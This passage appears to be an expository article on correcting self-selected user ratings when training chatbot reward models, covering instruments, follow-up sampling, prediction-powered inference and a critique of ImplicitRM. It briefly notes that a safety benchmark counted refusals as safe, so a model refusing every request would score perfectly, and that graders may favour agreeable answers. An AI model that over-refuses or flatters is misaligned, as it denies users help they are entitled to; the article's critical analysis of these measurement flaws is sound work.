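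In a simulation, Bücker gradually shifted a characteristic's effect on the outcome from a form the formula could use to one it couldn't. The ratio of relevance to exclusion violation stayed at about 1.3 until the formula could not represent the effect at all, then jumped to 285. Partly hiding a characteristic from the formula therefore does not help, but valid proxies can exist if they affect the outcome in a way the formula cannot express. They may also exist if the bank was predicting a different outcome or built its formula from a different population.

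Developers use predicted verdicts to choose which answers to show to users or send to annotators. If they show the answer that a reward model scores highest out of four, a grader that scores answers similarly gives higher grades to the answers users see than to the others, even among answers that would get the same verdict. Users don't need such predictions when they decide whether to rate an answer, because they already know their verdict.

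The remedy is to log the reward model's score and add it to X. The grade then has to help predict the rating even when that score is known. Using the same reward model as the grader would add nothing, and using a second model trained on the same comparisons might add little. A grader that runs the code in an answer could add more, because it uses information that the reward model may not have. No grader can help with answers that the software never shows, since they have no chance of being rated.

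### Graders that share the raters' tastes

Language-model graders may share some preferences with human raters, such as a preference for long or agreeable answers. A shared preference doesn't harm the correction if it affects R only through the verdict. For example, if length raises both the grade and the verdict, the path from F to R still runs through Y, and conditioning on Y blocks it. The shared preference also makes the grade a better predictor of the rating.

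Exclusion fails if length affects both the grader's verdicts and whether people rate. Suppose half the answers are long, half the answers of each length are good, and users rate long answers four times as often as short ones. Within each length, they are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. The grader passes 95% of good long answers and 40% of bad ones, but only 75% of good short answers and 10% of bad ones. Overall, it passes 55% of all answers, 91% of the rated good ones and 34% of the rated bad ones, so the formula estimates that 37% of answers are good. Applying the formula separately to long and short answers gives the correct figure of 50% for each.

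Length is easy to log, but the developer would need another classifier to measure how agreeable each answer is, and that classifier's errors would leave some of the connection between F and R in place. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the grader narrow, factual questions from a neutral point of view. In their experiment, prompts with information about the customer tended to predict the rating better, but were also more likely to pick up traits that affect whether that customer responds. If chatbot users' ratings depend heavily on tone, a neutral grader that ignores tone predicts them less well, and the estimate becomes less precise.

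## Randomised requests for ratings and follow-up samples

An automatic grader can correct for self-selected ratings only under an exclusion condition that developers can't verify from the log. Developers who are still collecting feedback can instead choose at random which users to ask, and so make fewer assumptions about them. Designs for this come mostly from surveys, medicine and economics, and the chatbot examples below apply them to feedback.

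### Randomly assigned interfaces

Suppose a developer randomly splits users into two groups. One group has the usual optional rating button, and the other has to rate each answer before continuing. The interface, Z, is an *instrument* if the graph has this form:

Z → R ← Y

Z has an arrow into R because the compulsory question produces more ratings. Only a random draw affects Z, so Z and Y share no causes. The *exclusion* condition is that Z has no arrow into Y, meaning that a user would give an answer the same verdict under either interface. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, since a compulsory question may annoy people and change their verdicts. The graph can also include unmeasured quality with arrows into both Y and R without invalidating the instrument.

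An instrument Z predicts who rates but not the rating Y, the reverse of a shadow variable. Every path from Z to Y runs through the collider R, which records whether an answer was rated, so Z and Y are independent among all answers but not among the rated ones. The developer therefore has to keep the unrated answers in the calculation.

| Interface | Rated good | Rated bad | Unrated | Possible share of good answers |
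| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optional button | 4% | 1% | 95% | 4% to 99% |
| Compulsory question | 42% | 38% | 20% | 42% to 62% |

In the compulsory group, 20% of answers have no rating because the users closed the window. The last column gives the worst-case bounds for each group. Apart from chance, both groups have the same true share, so it must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 42% and 62%. With 1,000 answers in the compulsory group, sampling error widens this range by about three points at each end.

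The optional group doesn't affect this result, but other interfaces might. Suppose a third group sees a one-tap "this helped" prompt, and users rate 46% of the answers good and 4% bad. That group's range is 46% to 96%. Taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across the groups gives a combined range of 46% to 62%, narrower than any single group's. Chen and colleagues prove in their work on multiple decision-makers that this procedure gives the narrowest range possible without further assumptions.

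The ranges can also reveal a faulty instrument. If users in the third group had rated 65% of answers good, no share of good answers could fit both that group and the compulsory one, so the interface must have changed people's verdicts. Overlapping ranges don't prove exclusion, though, and a range as wide as 4% to 99% will overlap with almost any other.

Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) narrow the range further by combining an instrument with an assumed direction for the bias. If good answers in the compulsory group are at least as likely to get a rating as bad ones, the true share of good answers can't exceed their share of that group's ratings, which is 42 out of 80, or 52.5%. The range is then 42% to 52.5%.

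### From a range to a single figure

Changing the interface can't reveal the verdicts of people who would leave without rating under either version. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that, in general, an instrument helps only when combined with an assumption that has identifying power. The exclusion assumption is enough to give a range of estimates. *The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (2025) explains that researchers need a "fourth" assumption, in addition to the three standard ones, to get a single estimate.

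Chen and colleagues use a condition called *no unmeasured common effect modifiers*. With two interfaces and a good-or-bad rating, it means that switching from the optional button to the compulsory question raises the chance of a rating by the same number of percentage points for good answers as for bad ones. The share of good answers is then the increase in good ratings divided by the increase in all ratings:

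(0.42 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.75 = 51%.

If the true share of good answers is 50%, the switch raises the chance of a rating by 76 points for good answers (from 8% to 84%) and by 74 points for bad ones (from 2% to 76%). These increases are close, so the condition nearly holds and the formula is nearly right. But the log would be the same if 60% of answers were good and the switch raised the chance of a rating by 63 points for good answers and 92.5 points for bad ones.

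Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the condition holds: the recorded features contain everything that predicts the outcome, the unrecorded causes of selection are independent of the unrecorded causes of the outcome, or the unrecorded factors add the same amount to the chance of selection whoever makes the decision. If users' verdicts affect whether they rate, the verdict is itself an unrecorded cause of selection, so in general only the third can apply. The researchers consider the condition too strong for many practical cases.

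James Heckman's selection model, from the 1970s, produces a single estimate by assuming a distribution for the unmeasured causes. A standard application is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who work. The model represents both willingness to respond and the outcome as a baseline plus a random term, and a person responds if their willingness is above zero. The two random terms follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that people with better outcomes are more likely to respond.

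For a continuous outcome, the analyst first estimates each person's chance of responding. The analyst then uses that chance to calculate the inverse Mills ratio, which is the average random term among people who respond, and adds the ratio to the outcome regression as a variable. Without an instrument, the correction depends entirely on the assumption that the random terms are normally distributed.

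In a version of the model for good-or-bad ratings, an answer is good if the user's satisfaction is above zero. With only the optional button, every value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits the log. With both interfaces, only a value of about 0.42 fits, and the estimated share of good answers is 47%. The equal-increase condition gave 51% from the same data. Both models fit the data exactly, so the four-point difference comes from their assumptions, and collecting data from more users would not remove it. In their work on customer ratings, Chen and colleagues warn that models such as Heckman's may be misspecified, which can make their estimates misleading.

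With the compulsory question, good ratings grew 10.5-fold and bad ones 38-fold. This rules out the assumption that the question multiplied the chance of a rating by the same factor for good and bad answers.

### Randomly assigned decision-makers

In bail cases, the judge can be the instrument, because courts often assign judges more or less at random and some judges release many more defendants than others. Another judge might have released a defendant whom the first detained, and the data would then include that defendant's outcome.

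A developer could try using the choice of annotator as an instrument, as with judges, since some annotators skip more often than others. But an annotator who decides whether to rate also produces the rating, whereas a judge decides whether a defendant goes free but not whether the defendant reoffends. If annotators who rarely skip are also stricter, the choice of annotator affects the rating Y directly, and the exclusion restriction fails.

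The developer can restore that separation by assigning each answer to a randomly chosen employee, who reads it and decides whether to forward it to an expert. The expert rates the forwarded answers without knowing who sent them. The employee is then a plausible instrument for the expert's rating. An employee who forwards most answers narrows the range more than one who forwards few.

Chen and colleagues train classifiers directly on such ranges. For each kind of case, their method compares how many extra errors each prediction could cause at worst. Suppose between 42% and 62% of one kind of answer are good. If 62% are good, predicting "bad" causes 24 more errors per 100 answers than predicting "good". If 42% are good, predicting "good" causes 16 more errors per 100 than predicting "bad". The method therefore favours "good", but gives the case a low weight in training (0.08 on a scale from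 0 to 1) because the two worst cases are so close.

They tested the method on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcome if the officer rejected it. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. Weighting by the recorded features did about as well as no correction. The new methods' advantage over the uncorrected classifiers grew as the hidden variable became more important, especially for the method based on ranges. That method also beat the single-figure method when the extra condition held, perhaps because the single-figure method divides one estimate by another, which is often unstable.

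Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues had already used differences between judges in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their technique, *contraction*, tests whether an algorithm would make better decisions than people, without filling in the missing outcomes. For example, moderators might check a chatbot's answers before users see them, with software assigning the answers to moderators at random and users rating every answer released.

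The most lenient moderator releases 900 of 1,000 answers, and 180 of those are bad. A stricter moderator releases 700 of 1,000, and 105 are bad. To test an automatic filter at the stricter moderator's release rate, the developer takes the lenient moderator's 900 answers and removes the 200 that the filter scores lowest. If 120 of the 200 are bad, then 60 bad answers remain among the 700, and the filter does better than the stricter moderator, who released 105.

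Contraction can't test release rates above the most lenient moderator's, which is 90% here, and it is imprecise if that moderator has handled few cases. It also tests the filter in combination with that moderator's decisions. Used alone, the filter might have released some of the 100 answers the moderator withheld, and nobody knows how users would have rated those.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 work on algorithmic frontiers shows that a range can be enough to choose between algorithms. They compare algorithms on accuracy for each of two groups of people, measured by the error rate, and on fairness, measured by how similar the groups are in how often they receive each decision. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other is better on one of these three measures and at least as good on the other two. Their criterion shows whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing algorithm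 on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

For example, a filter might block a kind of answer that makes up 10% of what each of two groups of users would see. If the developer knows only that between 55% and 90% of those answers are good in each group, releasing them would still reduce the filter's errors for both groups and leave the gap between their blocking rates unchanged. If the range included 50%, such as 42% to 62%, the developer couldn't tell whether releasing the answers would reduce errors.

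### Follow-up samples

The developer could also leave the rating button unchanged and take a random sample of the answers nobody rated. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. Jerzy Neyman developed the original design in 1938, and Hansen and Hurwitz applied it to people who didn't answer surveys in 1946. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) applies it to health records in which the chance of a missing outcome may depend on the outcome. Researchers can recover some of the missing values by telephoning patients or reading their charts.

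Let S be 1 if the developer follows up an answer and obtains a rating, and 0 otherwise. R has an arrow into S because only unrated answers are eligible for follow-up. If the developer picks among these at random and every follow-up succeeds, Y and S are independent among the unrated answers, even if Y has an arrow into R. The developer can then account for any amount of self-censoring in the original ratings.

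Suppose the developer picks 200 of the 9,500 unrated answers at random and asks the users who received them for a rating. All 200 respond, and they call 97 of the answers good, or 48.5%. The share of good answers in the whole log is then

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.485 = 0.04 + 0.46 = 50%,

with a 95% margin of about seven points either way. Self-selected ratings alone, in unlimited numbers, would leave the range at 4% to 99%. The 200 follow-ups reduce it to roughly 43% to 57%, with no assumption about why users rate.

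The developer would need roughly 900 follow-ups to reduce the margin to three points. The number would be only slightly higher for a log of a million answers, because precision depends mainly on sample size.

The follow-up sample also shows how strong the selection was, which could not be estimated from the original log. About 5,000 of the 10,000 answers are good, so users rated about 8% of the good answers and 2% of the bad ones.

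Follow-ups needn't be equally likely for every answer. *Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR* (2019) estimates mortality in an HIV treatment programme and notes that following up patients with particular histories can be more practical or informative than sampling all dropouts equally. In the log of code and chat, 1,600 code answers and 7,900 chat answers have no rating. An equal-chance sample of 200 would contain only about 34 code answers, giving a margin of about 17 points for unrated code answers. Sampling 100 of each, with weights of 16 and 79, reduces that margin to about 10 points and raises the overall margin only from about 7 points to 8.

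### When requested ratings differ from voluntary ones

People who have to rate an answer may press any button just to get past the question. Suppose a quarter of the ratings in the compulsory group were random clicks, split evenly between the two buttons. Then 10 points of the 42% good and 10 points of the 38% bad would be meaningless, leaving 32% genuinely good and 28% genuinely bad ratings. The true share of good answers could be anywhere from 32% to 72%, a range twice as wide as before, because the random ratings have to be treated as missing.

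The developer can detect some careless clicking by randomising which button comes first. If answers get a good rating 42% of the time when thumbs-up is first and 34% when it is second, about 8% of users may be pressing the first button regardless of the answer. This comparison doesn't reveal people who click at random, or people who rate more harshly because the question irritates them. The developer can limit the irritation by asking each user rarely.

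A user who gets a follow-up request a week later may have forgotten the answer, or may have tried its advice and changed their mind. The later rating may be a better guide to quality, but combining it with immediate ratings mixes two definitions of Y. Sending follow-ups soon after the answer reduces this problem.

Some people will also ignore the second request. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) makes worst-case assumptions only about people who don't respond to the follow-up. In one example, 536 of 1,980 participants in a survey experiment didn't complete the second questionnaire. The researchers drew 100 of them at random and offered $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 responded. The range for the experiment's average effect, on a scale from 0 to 6, narrowed from 3.25 points wide to 0.91.

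For the chatbot, suppose only 150 of the 200 users respond, and 73 call the answer good. The overall share of good answers could then be anywhere from 39%, if the other 50 would all have called theirs bad, to 62%, if they would all have called them good. Sampling error widens this range by about six points at each end. A developer willing to assume that half of the 50 resemble the people who responded can narrow the range to 44% to 56%, before sampling error. Paying more for each response to get more of them may be better than sending more requests that people ignore.

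Paid reviewers would respond nearly every time, but they would give their own verdicts rather than the users'. Medicine has the same problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, so experts judge what would have happened. According to the paper, whether an outcome is available may depend on the same judgments the model is meant to support, and on unmeasured factors at the bedside. Experts who share the treating doctors' pessimism could repeat their mistakes.

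Similarly, a reviewer may not know what the user wanted or whether the code ran on the user's computer. Suppose the 97 good verdicts came from reviewers, not users, and that on answers users had already rated, the reviewers approved of 90% of those users liked and 30% of those they disliked. If the same rates apply to unrated answers, users would like only (0.485 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 31%, of them, and the estimate for all answers would fall from 50% to 33%.

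This calculation treats the reviewer as a shadow variable, so the exclusion condition for graders applies again. The developer can avoid that condition by instead estimating the share of answers that reviewers would call good. This requires reviewers to grade a random sample of all the answers, but it doesn't require any user ratings. That share may be the more useful figure for factual accuracy or safety, but the developer needs to ask users whether they found an answer helpful.

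### Small random samples and large selected ones

A developer with 200 random ratings and many thousands of voluntary ones doesn't have to discard either set. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a model's predictions for every case and corrects them with a small random sample of true labels. The estimate is

average prediction for all unrated answers + average of (verdict − prediction) in the random sample.

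Suppose a model trained on the voluntary ratings predicts that 60% of the unrated answers are good. Among the 200 follow-ups, it wrongly predicts "good" for 27 answers and "bad" for four. It overestimates the share of good answers by 23 in 200, or 11.5 points, so the corrected share is 48.5%. The overall margin of error falls from about seven points to five, as if the developer had followed up about 350 answers. The correction works however unrepresentative the voluntary ratings were, as long as the model wasn't trained on the follow-ups. A worse model would reduce the margin less but would not introduce bias.

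This is the doubly robust formula with a propensity that the developer sets, so it doesn't need a correct model of why users rate. D'Amour similarly notes that the conditions for efficiently estimating the difference between live AI systems are particularly mild in a randomised trial. But the labelled sample has to be random. Chen and colleagues developed their method for customer ratings because platforms often have only self-selected labels, and basic prediction-powered inference doesn't apply to those.

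*Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* describes how developers can get more information from each label by combining predictions from several models, or by requesting labels for the most informative cases instead of sampling uniformly. For example, they could follow up more often on unrated answers where two graders disagree. Each answer still needs a known, positive chance of selection so that developers can weight it correctly.

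A sample large enough to estimate an average can be far too small to train a reward model. If the 200 follow-ups cover 20 kinds of answer equally, each kind has ten ratings and a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Training depends only on differences between rewards, so the overall correction is the least useful part. Training requires estimates of how selection differs between kinds of answer, which a small random sample provides poorly. The voluntary ratings contain far more detail about kinds of answer but can rank them in the wrong order. The developer can at least use the random sample as a test set to check whether a correction to the reward model brings its predictions closer to the verdicts of users who hadn't volunteered them.

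A sample also describes only the period it came from, so the developer has to decide how long to keep sampling. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simple version of this decision, in which all cases come from one population with an unknown success rate and the decision-maker learns a case's outcome only by accepting it. Accepting a success brings a gain, accepting a failure brings a loss, and rejecting a case brings neither. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept cases until the estimated success rate falls below a threshold, then stop permanently. An unlucky start can therefore end the learning even when the true success rate is high. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. By analogy, a developer who judges a kind of answer by its long-run value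 should keep showing it occasionally and asking for ratings, even after poor early results.

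## Reward models trained on self-selected feedback

A few hundred random ratings are enough to estimate an average but not to train a reward model. The alternative is to train on the much larger amount of feedback that users volunteer and correct for selection during training. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and some describe the resulting reward models as unbiased. Researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities present one such method, ImplicitRM, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (ICML 2026).

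### Copying as feedback

ImplicitRM learns from *implicit feedback*, meaning things users do for their own purposes, such as copying an answer or sharing it. In its model, a user copies an answer only if they are satisfied with it (Y = 1) and also act on that satisfaction (T = 1):

copy = Y × T.

A user who doesn't copy an answer may be disappointed with it, or may be satisfied but have no reason to copy it. Machine-learning researchers call such data *positive-unlabelled* because some cases are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative.

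The paper's graph has two routes from the recorded features X (the prompt and the answer) to the copy:

X → Y → copy

X → T → copy

Y and T are independent given X because no arrow connects them and they have no hidden common cause. This is the MAR assumption with T in place of R, but it achieves less here because the log contains less information. A rating log records who rated and what they said. With a copy log, we can determine both Y and T only when both are 1.

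The method sorts answers into four groups. Suppose users copy 40 of 1,000 answers of the same kind. The last two columns show two ways to divide these 1,000 answers among the groups.

| Group | Copied? | If 50% are satisfied and 8% act | If 80% are satisfied and 5% act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied, acts | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Dissatisfied, acts | No | 40 | 10 |
| Satisfied, doesn't act | No | 460 | 760 |
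| Dissatisfied, doesn't act | No | 460 | 190 |

The second group is a little artificial, since a dissatisfied user "acts" by declining to copy.

### How ImplicitRM learns

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks on top of the same frozen language model. One estimates p(X), the chance that the user is satisfied, and later serves as the reward model. The other estimates t(X), the chance that the user acts.

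Each training step starts by using the current estimates to calculate the probability that each answer belongs to each group. A copied answer is certainly in the first group. For an uncopied answer, the probability that the user was satisfied but didn't act is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt),

apart from a small constant that the researchers add. The denominator is the chance of no copy. With p at 50% and t at 8%, this comes to 0.46 / 0.96, or 48%.

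The method then uses these probabilities as labels. If s is the probability that the user was satisfied, the reward model's loss is the average over all answers of

−[s log p(X) + (1 − s) log(1 − p(X))].

In this example, an uncopied answer counts as 48% good and 52% bad, whereas a naive model would count it as entirely bad. The loss for t has the same form, but with s replaced by the probability that the user acted. The method holds the group probabilities fixed while it updates both networks, then recalculates those probabilities from the new estimates.

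This alternation resembles expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) had already proposed an EM-based method for positive-unlabelled data in which some positive cases are more likely than others to be labelled.

### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

The paper proves that if the group probabilities are correct, the reward model's loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss the developer would calculate from every user's true verdict. The proof averages s over copied and uncopied answers, which gives the true chance of satisfaction.

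The proof is sound, but its premise already contains the answer. For any kind of answer,

share satisfied = share copied + share uncopied × (chance that an uncopied answer satisfied the user).

The log gives the first two quantities on the right. A developer who also knew the third could calculate the share satisfied directly. With 4% copied and a 48% chance of satisfaction for the rest, it is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.48, or 50%. ImplicitRM calculates the third quantity from p and t, which it is trying to learn. So the theorem proves that correct estimates give the correct loss, but not that training will produce them.

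### Two explanations for the same copies

Both explanations in the table predict 40 copies and 960 uncopied answers. So does any other pair of percentages whose product is 4%. At one extreme, 4% of users are satisfied and all of them act. At the other, all users are satisfied and 4% act. ImplicitRM uses the estimates that make the recorded copies most likely, but for each kind of answer that likelihood depends only on p × t, so more data would make the estimate of the product more precise without showing what p and t are separately.

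The alternating updates don't separate them either. If training starts with estimates of 50% satisfied and 8% acting, the groups contain 40 + 460 = 500 satisfied users and 40 + 40 = 80 who act, so the next estimates are again 50% and 8%. Estimates that start at 80% and 5% also stay the same. If both estimates start at 50%, repeated updates bring both to 20%, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The two losses don't determine which network represents satisfaction. Swapping p and t turns one loss into the other, and in the paper's experiments the two networks have the same structure and input. If the "action" network learned satisfaction and the "satisfaction" network learned action, the model would fit the copies equally well.

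The assumption that Y and T are independent doesn't help. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that, for positive-unlabelled data in general,

P(copied | X) = e(X) × P(satisfied | X),

where e(X) is the chance of acting *among satisfied users*. This holds whether or not dissatisfied users act equally often, because they never copy.

Assuming independence does matter if the log also contains negative feedback, as the log of 10,000 answers does. Several populations fit that log, and assuming independence means choosing the one with 80% good answers, which is wrong if users' opinions of an answer affect whether they rate it.

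A wrong estimate of satisfaction does less damage if it preserves the order of answers to the same prompt. If the chance that a user acts depends only on the prompt, copy rates rank the answers correctly without any correction. For example, if 5% of satisfied users copy the answer, one that satisfies 80% of users gets copied 4% of the time, and one that satisfies 50% gets copied 2.5% of the time. A naive model would rank the two answers correctly but shrink the reward gap between them from 1.39 to 0.49.

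Copy rates can rank answers in the opposite order from user satisfaction if the chance that a satisfied user copies an answer depends on the answer. Users may read a short piece of advice and leave, but copy a long block of code. If the advice satisfies 80% of users and 2% of those copy it, its copy rate is 1.6%. If the code satisfies 50% and 8% of those copy it, its copy rate is 4%. We can't tell from copy rates alone whether the code is better or just more useful to copy.

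### What could separate satisfaction from action

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the general problem "ill-defined", because either a low chance of being positive or a low chance of being labelled can explain any unlabelled case. It proposes a condition called *local certainty* to resolve this ambiguity. When cases are grouped by the features that affect labelling, each group must contain some cases that are certainly positive.

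Suppose a code answer always satisfies the user if it passes their tests. If users copy 8% of the answers that pass, then 8% of satisfied users copy the answer. If users copy 4% of all code answers, half of all code answers must be satisfactory. This assumes that satisfied users whose code passed are no more likely to copy it than other satisfied users. That assumption is questionable, since people may copy code because it passed. The paper argues that certainty in every group is unnecessary if both probabilities change smoothly with the features that affect labelling.

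A developer can also assume a mathematical form for the two probabilities. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that if both probabilities are logistic functions of the features, with different parameters, the data determine those parameters. The separation then depends on both curves being exactly logistic. The developer still has to decide which curve represents satisfaction, since swapping the two leaves their product unchanged. ImplicitRM's neural networks are much more flexible than logistic functions, so they rule out fewer possible explanations.

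An automatic grader can narrow the range if its grades satisfy the exclusion condition for a shadow variable. In that case, if it passes 90% of copied answers, it also passes 90% of all satisfactory answers. If it passes 55% of all answers, the satisfactory answers it passes are at most 55% of the total, so at most 0.55 / 0.90, or 61%, of all answers are satisfactory, which rules out 80%. The grades can't narrow the range to a single figure, as they did with ratings, because a copy log contains no answers known to be bad, so there is no way to measure how often the grader passes bad answers.

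A more prominent copy button would help less than a follow-up sample, which would show how many users liked answers they didn't copy. If the button doubled the copy rate from 4% to 8%, the developer would learn that satisfied users had become twice as likely to copy an answer and that at least 8% of users were satisfied. But both earlier explanations would still fit the data, with either 16% or 10% of satisfied users now copying.

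### How the experiments simulated selection

ImplicitRM tested its method on three public datasets that already had ratings for every answer, and simulated which answers users would copy. It used the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each scale at its median into good and bad.

According to the paper's appendix, a simulated user acts with probability 0.5^(1 − Y), which is 100% if the answer is good and 50% if it is bad. Action therefore depends on the true verdict, which contradicts the independence in the graph. The researchers then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen proportion α of good answers had a copy.

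This mismatch with the theory is harmless. Bad answers never get a copy, so whether their simulated users act doesn't affect the data. Every good answer shows a copy with the same probability, α. A simulation in which every user acted with probability α, whatever they thought of the answer, would produce the same kind of data and satisfy the independence assumption.

The equal chances are a more serious limitation. The researchers motivate the method with the example of users who copy factual answers but rarely copy from open-ended chats. Their simulation, as described in the appendix, has no such difference between kinds of answer. It also makes the task easier by giving each answer a single fixed verdict. Every good answer is certain to be satisfactory, so the data come close to meeting the condition of local certainty, whereas even the best kind of answer will disappoint some real users.

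### Accuracy on the simulated copies

The researchers measured accuracy with R² on a test set with all the true labels. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than giving every answer the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction (uncopied counts as bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
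| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets, but it leads the next-best method by only 0.03 to 0.05. On HelpSteer, its predictions still explain less than a third of the variation. SelectMix has a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

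Plain propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and barely better on UltraFeedback. The researchers attribute the weakness of such methods to still counting uncopied answers as bad. That problem comes from how the researchers applied weighting to copies. A developer who knows how often satisfied users copy answers can correct for the false negatives as well. If satisfied users copy 8% of the time, 40 copies represent 500 satisfactory answers, so 460 of the 960 uncopied answers must also be satisfactory.

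But such a correction needs an accurate propensity. According to *PUe* (2026), which develops weighting methods for positive-unlabelled data, a wrong propensity close to zero can cause large bias. In the example, estimating the propensity at 4% instead of 8% would raise the estimated share of satisfactory answers from 50% to 100%.

ImplicitRM also improved on the uncorrected method when built on five other language models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² rose from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.613 to 0.806 with Qwen3-32B. These tests are useful because the default base model was itself a reward model, which could have made satisfaction easier to detect.

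ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected method was largest when few good answers were copied. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers were copied and about 0.10 when 90% were. Real feedback can be much scarcer than in the 10% case, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot.

The researchers disabled parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. When they stopped updating the action network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They concluded that the chance of acting differs between answers. But if they hid copies of good answers at random, the network had no such difference to learn. R² may have fallen only because the frozen network's estimate of the overall chance of acting was wrong.

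### Safety after further training

The researchers then fine-tuned two language models using reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the share judged safe.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, no correction | Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | Qwen3-4B, no correction | Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
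| HarmBench | 83.8% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 88.3% | 80.9% | 89.7% |

ImplicitRM also beat the three other corrected methods in this comparison. The judge was instructed to count refusals as safe, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The scores therefore don't show whether the models remained helpful.

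The simulated users also copied only answers with low harm scores. People who ask a chatbot for harmful help may be more likely to copy a harmful answer than a refusal, and some users in chatbot logs praised the model for not refusing. If the data includes copies from such users, a perfect correction for selection could make the reward model less safe, because it would recover what they liked.

### Adding a correction for mistaken feedback

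ImplicitRM assumes that users who copy an output always approve of it. The researchers acknowledge that users may click by mistake, and leave that problem for later work. A user might also copy faulty code to ask a colleague what is wrong with it.

In March 2026, several of the same researchers addressed mistaken feedback with a method called CausalRM. According to the abstract, *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, combines two corrections. One modifies the training loss to account for errors in the feedback, and the other weights each piece of feedback by the probability that a user would give any for that response. The researchers report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

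The simplest noise correction adjusts the recorded ratings for known error rates, like the formula for an imperfect grader. Suppose 10% of satisfied users press thumbs-down by mistake and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-up. If 80% of the recorded ratings are thumbs-up, then (0.80 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or about 88%, of the users who rated were satisfied. The developer needs to know both error rates and can't work them out from the ratings alone, because 80% thumbs-up would also fit 80% satisfied users who make no mistakes.

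According to the abstract, the selection problem is that users give feedback on responses "they feel strongly about". If users feel differently about the same response, whether a rating is missing depends on the rating itself, which is called self-censoring. Weighting by a propensity that depends only on the response would not remove the resulting bias.

### Users who choose what to read

Reward models can also mislead when every user gives a rating, because users choose what to ask. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, treats this as confounding, because a user's background affects both the prompt and the rating. In a hypothetical version of the paper's medical example, experts write 90% of the specialised questions a chatbot receives, and an answer full of jargon satisfies 80% of experts but only 30% of laypeople. If everyone rates the answer, 75% of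 the ratings are good. That figure is correct for the people who currently ask, but it would fall to 55% if laypeople asked half the questions. A correction for missing ratings can't change the 75%, because no ratings are missing.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) avoids this selection bias by using data from readers who didn't choose their texts. In the paper's example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. Crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts to annotators at random, so what annotators read doesn't depend on their tastes.

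Their method, *causal preference optimisation*, doesn't need a reward model. It estimates how readers would respond to a new language model's texts from the average of

(chance that the language model writes the text / chance that the experiment assigns it) × reader's response.

Suppose an experiment shows readers equal numbers of blunt and flattering texts, and 80% of readers approve of the blunt ones but only 60% approve of the flattering ones. To estimate approval for a language model that writes blunt texts 75% of the time, we weight the blunt texts by 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 and the flattering ones by 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. The estimated approval is (1.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60) / 2 = 75%. Training adjusts the language model to raise this estimate.

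A doubly robust version adds a model that predicts readers' responses. The model can learn from much larger amounts of self-selected feedback because the randomised data correct its errors. If the assignment probabilities are right, the estimate remains unbiased even when the predictions are wrong.

The researchers tested this with a randomised experiment in which people read short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and said how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. To imitate severe confounding, they reversed the sign of every response in the data for the prediction model, so the most persuasive texts appeared to be the least persuasive. The comparison method, which relied on predictions alone, then did significantly worse than with correct data. The doubly robust method improved, but the researchers do not explain why.

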